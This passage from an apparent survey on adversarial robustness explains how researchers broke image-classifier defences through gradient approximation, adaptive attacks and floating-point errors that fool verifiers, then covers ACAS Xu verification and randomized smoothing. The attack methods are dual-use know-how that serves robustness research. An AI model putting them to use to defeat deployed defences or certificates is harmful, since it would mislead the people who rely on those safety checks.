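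*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes of obfuscated gradients and a way for an attacker to overcome each. "Shattered" gradients come from steps such as rounding or JPEG compression, which have no useful slope. The attacker runs the real defence to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. If the step barely changes the image, the smooth function can just return its input unchanged. This method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. "Stochastic" gradients come from random choices inside the defence, and the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Gradients that vanish or explode usually come from a long loop of calculations, which the attacker can bypass with BPDA or by rewriting the problem in other variables. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9 per cent, close to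 the earlier result from SPSA.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because ordinary gradients don't work on such rows, its designers built a special attack, trained the network to resist it and reported 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced the encoding's sudden steps with ramps when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. A network without thermometer encoding, trained against ordinary gradient attacks, does better.

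In the designers' own results, a black-box attack had reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, lower than their white-box attack had. A white-box attacker knows more about the model, so the white-box attack must have failed to find some adversarial examples.

Other checks based on the same logic can also expose a bad evaluation. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack. A larger budget should let more attacks succeed, and an unlimited budget should let all of them succeed, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. Random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. An evaluation can pass all these checks and still be bad.

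Some teams had considered the attack that would break their defence and dismissed it. The designers of random resizing and padding wrote that attacking over a larger set of random choices would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradient over random draws reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

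Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen defences, chosen from three leading conferences to cover a range of strategies, and substantially reduced the accuracy of each. Most of the defences added no robustness. All but one of the teams behind them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

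One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept and makes the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0 per cent at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. After 100 steps using these averaged gradients, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

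Masking can also happen by accident. A defence based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through the function log(exp(y)). Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Once the attackers removed the function, the defence failed.

*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector that relied on a real difference between ordinary images and the adversarial examples that standard attacks produce. Those attacks either push the model's confidence abnormally high or leave the image so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the label. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues then searched for a small change to each image that would give it the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, adding noise during the search. The classifier mislabelled every attacked image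 and the detector caught none of them, because it recognised only particular kinds of attack.

Several errors recurred across the original evaluations:

- Researchers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.
- They maximised a loss that was a poor stand-in for success, so that even a perfect search could have failed. This came up with five of the thirteen.
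- They stopped too early. The k-winners-take-all evaluation used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, although restarts alone often lower accuracy by 10 points or more.
- They relied on adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy. Even the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't test a claim of 50 per cent accuracy.
- They trained the defended network against an attack too weak to find its adversarial examples, and ended up with less robustness than ordinary adversarial training gives.

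These errors were harder to spot in complex defences. One defence combined three networks, four scores and a lot of randomness, and standard attacks did badly against it. But it mislabelled an unaltered image 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defence mislabelled it.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. They concluded that the difficulty lay in adapting known techniques to each defence, and that nobody could automate this. (Defences for language models later went through the same cycle.) In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents could do it, giving them the paper and code for 51 real defence implementations. The best agent broke 21 per cent. Another agent broke 75 per cent of simplified, textbook-style defences but only 13 per cent of the real ones. These results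 date from March 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the one defence in the 2018 table that held up, means training a network on adversarial examples of itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

θ* = arg min_θ E [ max { ℓ(m_θ(x + δ), y) : every |δ_i| ≤ ε } ]

The trainer tries to minimise the adversarial risk from earlier, where δ is the allowed change to the image. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs projected gradient descent against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The adjustment makes those adversarial examples out of date, so the trainer generates new ones for the next batch.

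The attack only approximates the inner maximum, so training could make adversarial examples harder for the attack to find without removing them. This does happen when the attack takes a single step from the original image. Uesato and colleagues checked whether it also happens with a many-step attack. Their network kept 47 per cent accuracy under projected gradient descent and 51 per cent under SPSA. Only 0.2 per cent of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. That share should have been much higher if training had merely obscured the network's gradients.

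Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also measured 47 per cent accuracy under attack for the approach of Mądry and colleagues, and could not refute the original claim. A later and stronger set of attacks, described below, gave 44.04 per cent. The networks in these tests were not all identical, but the drop was only about three points, whereas stronger attacks took PixelDefend from 75 per cent to under 10 and the guided denoiser from 75 per cent to zero. The apparent robustness of the Mądry approach was probably close to its true robustness, though without a proof nobody can rule out a much better attack.

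Some of the remaining gap may come from the loss. Xia and colleagues found that some failed attacks on an adversarially trained network had raised the loss as much as successful attacks did. These failed attacks had moved probability away from the right label but spread it over several wrong ones, so no wrong label overtook the right one. They call this a gradient trap. An attack that aims at one wrong label at a time is less likely to fail this way.

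The claim held up, but it was modest. The network still mislabels more than half of the images under attack. Without an attack it mislabels about 13 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary network. The robustness is also specific to the threat model. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4 per cent correctly, while three adversarially trained ones labelled between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. However, adversarial training does help when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

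### A standard set of attacks

Designing an adaptive attack for every new defence takes a lot of expert time, and different experts' results are hard to compare. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced a standardised alternative, AutoAttack, in 2020. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the field's standard tool.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One tries to produce any wrong label, and the other uses a different loss to target particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as robust only if none of the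 four attacks changes its label. The user has no settings to choose, which removes one common way of weakening an attack by mistake.

The choice of attack can affect the measured robustness of even a sound defence. In a demonstration on 50 images, Croce and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a basic gradient attack, and the network still classified 58 per cent correctly. With a reduced version of AutoAttack that used only its two gradient attacks, accuracy was 52 per cent. According to *RobustBench*, AutoAttack lowered almost all of the accuracy figures originally reported for published defences.

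RobustBench is a public ranking of defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the comparison fair, it generally admits only defences that have usable gradients, make no random choices and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions exclude the three causes of masking identified in 2018. RobustBench's organisers argue that a fixed set of attacks gives mostly accurate results under these conditions, but they also invite adaptive attacks and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

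A good AutoAttack score therefore shows that a model resists four strong, varied and correctly run attacks, but the model may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

### Planting an adversarial example

Another approach is to test the attack instead of the defence. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues proposed the binarization test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The test gives the attack a network that is known to have an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it.

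For each test image, the researcher draws random points well inside the ε-neighbourhood and others on its edge. The researcher then replaces only the last layer of the defended network, training the new layer to tell the inner points from the edge points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the original image gets one label and the edge points get the other, so every edge point is a known adversarial example within the budget. The researcher runs the original evaluation's attack on this modified network, and the attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95 per cent of images. The researcher also runs a purely random search with a similar number of tries to check whether the test was too easy.

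Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, all of which fell to stronger attacks. Eleven of the evaluations failed, including those of two defences that had no published break at the time. For one of these two, the attack found the planted example for only 4 per cent of images because a bug let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the bug and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15 per cent to at most 1 per cent. The evaluation of the other defence, a detector, had ignored the detector itself. That defence's accuracy fell from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

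The remaining two evaluations passed the test despite being flawed. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this flaw because the planted network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search alone succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

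An attack that fails the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness, though the defence may still be good. Passing shows that the attack can find at least one kind of adversarial example through the network's layers, but natural ones may be harder to find. Some attacks broke a defence and still failed the test, which suggests that the true accuracy of those defences is even lower than the accuracy measured under those attacks.

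### The ranking in 2026

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 had 99 entries. The top entry was an adversarially trained network with 73.71 per cent accuracy under attack and 93.68 per cent without. It was much larger than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. Four published defences near the bottom scored below 2 per cent under attack.

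The second entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), briefly appeared to set a new record. It takes a finished network and adds a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. Adding this step to the top network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, and AutoAttack confirmed the figure. But the step, much like rounding, creates flat stretches where the output does not change with the input. When evaluators used BPDA, a technique published in 2018, accuracy fell to 73.10 per cent, slightly below that of the network without the step, though the underlying adversarial training still worked.

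AutoAttack has overestimated other defences by more. A 2021 defence that added a differential-equation layer to an adversarially trained network scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but 64.20 per cent when evaluators used adversarial examples made for the original network. A version of k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent. RobustBench flags AutoAttack's figures for these two defences as potentially unreliable, but not its figure for MeanSparse. For single adversarially trained networks without added components, the lowest known accuracy under attack is at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's figure, partly because many of these networks have had no adaptive evaluation.

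The ranking of defences also depends on the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested leading defences against black-box attacks, and the model with the best AutoAttack result did worse than the other top models. That model combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and black-box attackers often design their attacks on substitute models that resemble ordinary networks.

Attackers make mistakes too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* examines a 2024 attack that appeared to break a defence. The attack's code let pixel values change by as much as 160 levels, 20 times the permitted 8. Within the proper limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Such an error is easier to confirm than a weak evaluation, because anyone can measure whether the altered images stay within the limit.

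One entry in the ranking is a small five-layer network that its designers trained to be easy to verify. AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64 per cent, and a verifier proves that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24 per cent, so the true figure lies within that 0.4-point range. Without any attack, the network labels only 44.73 per cent of images correctly.

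## Proving properties of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network

Verifiers work best on small networks with few inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a verifier to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers still use the prototype's networks to compare verifiers.

### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

ACAS Xu takes seven inputs: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It gives one of five outputs: "clear of conflict", which means that the aircraft can keep its course, or a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right.

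The developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers, with about 13,000 weights. It scores each possible advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

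Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network because it also accepts every distance and angle between the simulated ones.

### Ten properties

Each property sets limits on the five inputs and a condition on the scores. Property 3, for example, covers an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and heading almost directly towards the aircraft. The aircraft flies at 980 feet a second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. Within these limits, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

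The verifier, Reluplex, searches for an input that satisfies the limits but violates the condition. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds throughout the region.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
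| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
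| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
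| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 cases, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5. Apart from the timeouts, this took about ten days of computing.

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the error was in the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

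The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table on the input Reluplex found. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, the one clear error that Reluplex found, and the developers planned to retrain the network. However, testing could not have supplied the 130 proofs.

### Bounds and cases on a toy network

A much smaller network is enough to show how such a proof works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

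y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method is to track intervals. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, a − b and b − a would both have to be 1, which is impossible, but tracking intervals ignores how the two values are related.

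The verifier can instead split the problem on the sign of a − b. If a is at least b, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

Splitting can produce a very large number of cases. If n copies of this network run side by side, each with its own inputs, and their outputs are added, the true maximum of the total is n, but intervals give a bound of 2n. Each split lowers that bound by 1 within its branch. To prove that the total is at most n + 0.5, the verifier therefore has to split on all n copies before it can prove any branch. This produces 2^n cases, which is 1,024 for ten copies and about 10^15 for fifty.

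### How Reluplex avoids most splits

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so in the worst case there are 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to decide whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Simplex starts with a guess that breaks some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

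Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that is equivalent to the toy network with b fixed at 0. They ask whether any a between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5.

1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. This breaks the limit on y, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. The two ReLU outputs must now add up to 0.5, so it raises the first output to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so it raises the input to 0.5.
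4. That input equals a, so a becomes 0.5 as well. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, which matches its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting. On the real networks, it splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other ReLUs, and splitting on about 10 per cent of them was often enough to fix the rest. For property 8, it never had more than 69 nested splits.

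Katz and colleagues also gave five existing solvers eight simpler questions about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Two of the solvers answered none, two answered two each, and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Why some cases stay hard

Katz and colleagues argued that the problem Reluplex solves is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, confirmed this after finding and repairing two errors in the original proof.

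The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given linear limits whose output also lies within given linear limits. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if a computer can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in NP quickly. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists, and this question is called P versus NP.

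One part of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input as evidence, since a computer can run the network on it and check the result, but they didn't rule out that the input might need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and known methods can quickly find an input that satisfies the limits or show that there is none.

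The other part translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the clause values, so here the total is 3 exactly when the whole formula is true.

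The inputs can also be fractions, and if every input is one half, every clause comes to 1, whatever the formula. The translation therefore has to force each input to be 0 or 1. To do this, Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number (not a perturbation budget here), and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. However, an input of one half gives 0, which is allowed.

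Sälzer and Lange's repair in effect uses the toy network with b set to one half. The network computes ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the distance between x and one half, which is one half only if x is 0 or 1. Requiring this distance to be one half for every input makes the translation correct, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). These results are about the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier.

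### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Newer verifiers need fewer splits because they start from better bounds. Intervals bound a ReLU's output by two constants, while linear bound propagation uses two straight lines. If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. For the toy network, this gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier proves the claim without splitting. For n copies, it gets a bound of n in one calculation, whereas intervals needed 2^n cases.

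Linear bounds can also be too loose to prove a true claim. For example, y is at most a + b because neither input is negative, but the linear bound still allows y to be 1 when a and b are both 0. Splitting on the sign of a − b proves the claim, because y is a − b in one branch and b − a in the other, and neither can exceed a + b.

Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if this proves the claim. Otherwise it splits on a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, computes a new bound for each branch, and discards any branch where the bound proves the claim. It keeps splitting the remaining branches until none are left, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

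The leading tool of this type is α,β-CROWN. The α is the slope of the line αz that bounds a ReLU from below. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make a proof attempt fail but can't produce a false proof. In the toy network, slopes of 1 and 0 for the two ReLUs give y ≥ a − b, which could be as low as −1, while equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to get the tightest bound it can. The β values are adjustable multipliers that bring the condition from each split, such as "a is at least b", into the bound. These calculations run efficiently on graphics processors (GPUs).

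### What verifiers settled in 2025

α,β-CROWN won the 2025 round of the annual verification competition, whose results appear in a report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The ACAS Xu task set now applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 tasks. Three tools settled all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per task, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These include the five cases on which Reluplex had timed out.

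The results of α,β-CROWN on other networks were more mixed:

| Networks | Weights | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A task's difficulty depends on more than the network's size. The VGG-16 tasks range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a small enough change leaves few ReLUs undecided. The vision transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformers in that task set had already been reduced to two or three layers. The set also excludes images that a simple verifier could prove safe and images that an attack could break, so these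 figures do not measure how robust the networks are.

Language models are transformers too, and the largest have around a trillion weights. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

For the sentence classifiers, these proofs cover little of the language system. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which becomes a point in a 30-dimensional space. The task designers reworded a sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then checks that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording may land outside the box.

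### What a proved property leaves open

Even a correct proof may establish less than its description suggests. Under property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet a second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change an aircraft's heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. Proving the property rules out a dangerous "clear of conflict" at the last moment, but it doesn't show whether the warning comes early enough.

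None of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Avoiding one also depends on how the aircraft responds, what the intruder does, how accurate the sensors are, and how the system switches between its 45 networks. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of aircraft motion to show that following the advice prevents collisions. Some verifiers, including CORA, can now analyse a network together with a mathematical model of the vehicle it controls, over a limited period.

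The ACAS Xu properties have one big advantage over most certificates for image classifiers. The network's inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can define a whole class of situations as a region of input values. Property 7, for example, covers every angle and every distance up to 60,760 feet. A certificate for an image classifier usually covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image.

A network is locally robust at a point x if its answer stays the same whenever no input changes by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested this for one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At the first point, Reluplex proved that the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At the fifth, the network was robust even for δ = 0.1, but the proof took four hours, compared with six seconds for δ = 0.01. The results varied from point to point, and tests at five points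 tell us little about the rest of the input space.

Global robustness covers all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues required that small changes to the input never change any score by more than a fixed amount. They couldn't require that the answer never change, because any network that gives more than one answer has a boundary between answers, and a small change can move a nearby input across it. To check the requirement on scores, the verifier runs two copies of the network side by side on inputs that differ by at most δ. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. Reluplex could complete the check only for small networks.

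### Rounding errors

A proof in exact arithmetic can also fail to hold for the network in use, because computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Software libraries carry out a network's sums in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

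Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. As a safeguard, Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They targeted the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They took an image that had been verified as robust and darkened it until it only just passed verification. They then used the verifier to find the image in the permitted neighbourhood that was closest to being mislabelled. Finally, they made random changes of at most two ten-millionths to its pixels, keeping those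 that helped, until rounding errors changed the label.

They tried this on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five standard ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found adversarial examples where the verifier had declared there were none. A fast GPU method with larger rounding errors failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four methods failed in 8 to 18 cases each.

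The attack started from darkened images, so it did not refute the certificate of any original test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports an attack that found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Verifiers with looser bounds are harder to exploit, because an image needs a larger margin of safety to be certified. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool it by designing the network themselves. This matters if a company relies on a verifier's result when accepting networks from outsiders.

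An obvious precaution is to verify a slightly larger neighbourhood than necessary, for example ε = 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors by any amount. They discuss three sounder repairs:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier could calculate with fractions, but this would probably be too slow, and the proof would hold only if the network also ran in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.
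- **Conservative rounding.** The verifier could round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, with enough allowance for the network's own rounding. This is more practical, but the allowance depends on the software and hardware that run the network, so the certificate should specify them.
- **Quantised networks.** Designers could restrict weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. Researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust.

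In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

Verifiers can also give wrong answers that have little to do with rounding. One set of 50 tasks contained only networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the set, found the counterexamples in all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the 50 as safe, and CORA reported 18. Under the exact scoring, these wrong answers earned points. The competition does not yet require evidence for an answer of "safe", but Kaulen and colleagues name such a requirement as a long-term goal.

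## Certifying large image classifiers by sampling

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, unlike verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which analyse its internals. It adds random noise to an image many times, counts how often the network gives each label, and calculates from the counts how far an attacker would have to move the image to change the majority label. Two teams had proved such guarantees by 2018, but their guarantees understated the distance. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest distance the counts alone can justify. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

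### From a vote to a radius

The method turns an ordinary network, the base classifier f, into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x. Each pixel value in a copy gets its own random change from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues use four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
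2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Calculate from this count a lower bound p on the candidate's true share of the vote. The probability that the bound is too high is at most 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, certify the label for all changes with an ℓ2 size below R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for a share of 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about 2 for 97.7 per cent.

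Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, p is the value at which this result has a probability of only 0.001. Solving p^100,000 = 0.001 gives p ≈ 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 1.9. The radius falls to about 1.1 if 99 per cent of the copies agree, and to 0.12 if 60 per cent agree. Taking more samples increases the radius only slightly, to about 2.2 if a million copies all get the same label.

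An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 can change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, 100 values by 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

### Why the vote limits the attacker

Random noise rarely produces adversarial examples, but how often it pushes an input across the boundary between two labels gives some information about how far away that boundary is.

If f has a flat boundary at distance D from the image, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects whether a noisy copy crosses it. This part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The share of copies that stay on the correct side is therefore Φ(D/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. If that share is p, then D = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the formula for the radius.

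Real boundaries are curved, so the proof has to show that no other shape is worse for the defender than a flat one. In the worst case, an opponent designs f, subject only to the condition that f gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies of x. The opponent can give wrong labels to the remaining share, 1 − p, and chooses them to do as much damage as possible once an attacker changes the image by δ.

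That change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Points far out in the direction of δ become much more likely, and points on the opposite side become less likely. The opponent therefore does best by putting all the wrong labels as far out in the direction of δ as possible, which produces a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the attack, the right label's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

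where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

The argument assumes nothing about f, so it works for a network of any size or design. Nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone, because the opponent's classifier would produce the same vote, and an attacker could change its majority label with a step just longer than R.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 size of about 194, roughly 100 times the radius of 1.9. An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them.

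### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On a task with 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at radius 0.5 with a noise level of σ = 0.25, and 12 per cent at radius 3.0 with σ = 1. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, and accuracy without any attack fell from 67 per cent at the lower noise level to 44 per cent at the higher one.

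The biggest improvement came from image generators. A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by removing noise from them, and a smoothed classifier also needs noise removed from its inputs. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier without retraining either. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the pair as a single unit. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1 per cent, 14 points above the previous best.

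Carlini and colleagues removed the noise in a single pass. The many small steps that a diffusion model normally takes gave lower accuracy, and they suspect the extra steps destroy information about the original picture. *DensePure* (2022) used the same two models but denoised each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each, and took a vote among the results.

Two papers from 2025 address the remaining weaknesses. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so its output differs more from the original image as σ grows. Training the classifier on the most harmful of these errors improved certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

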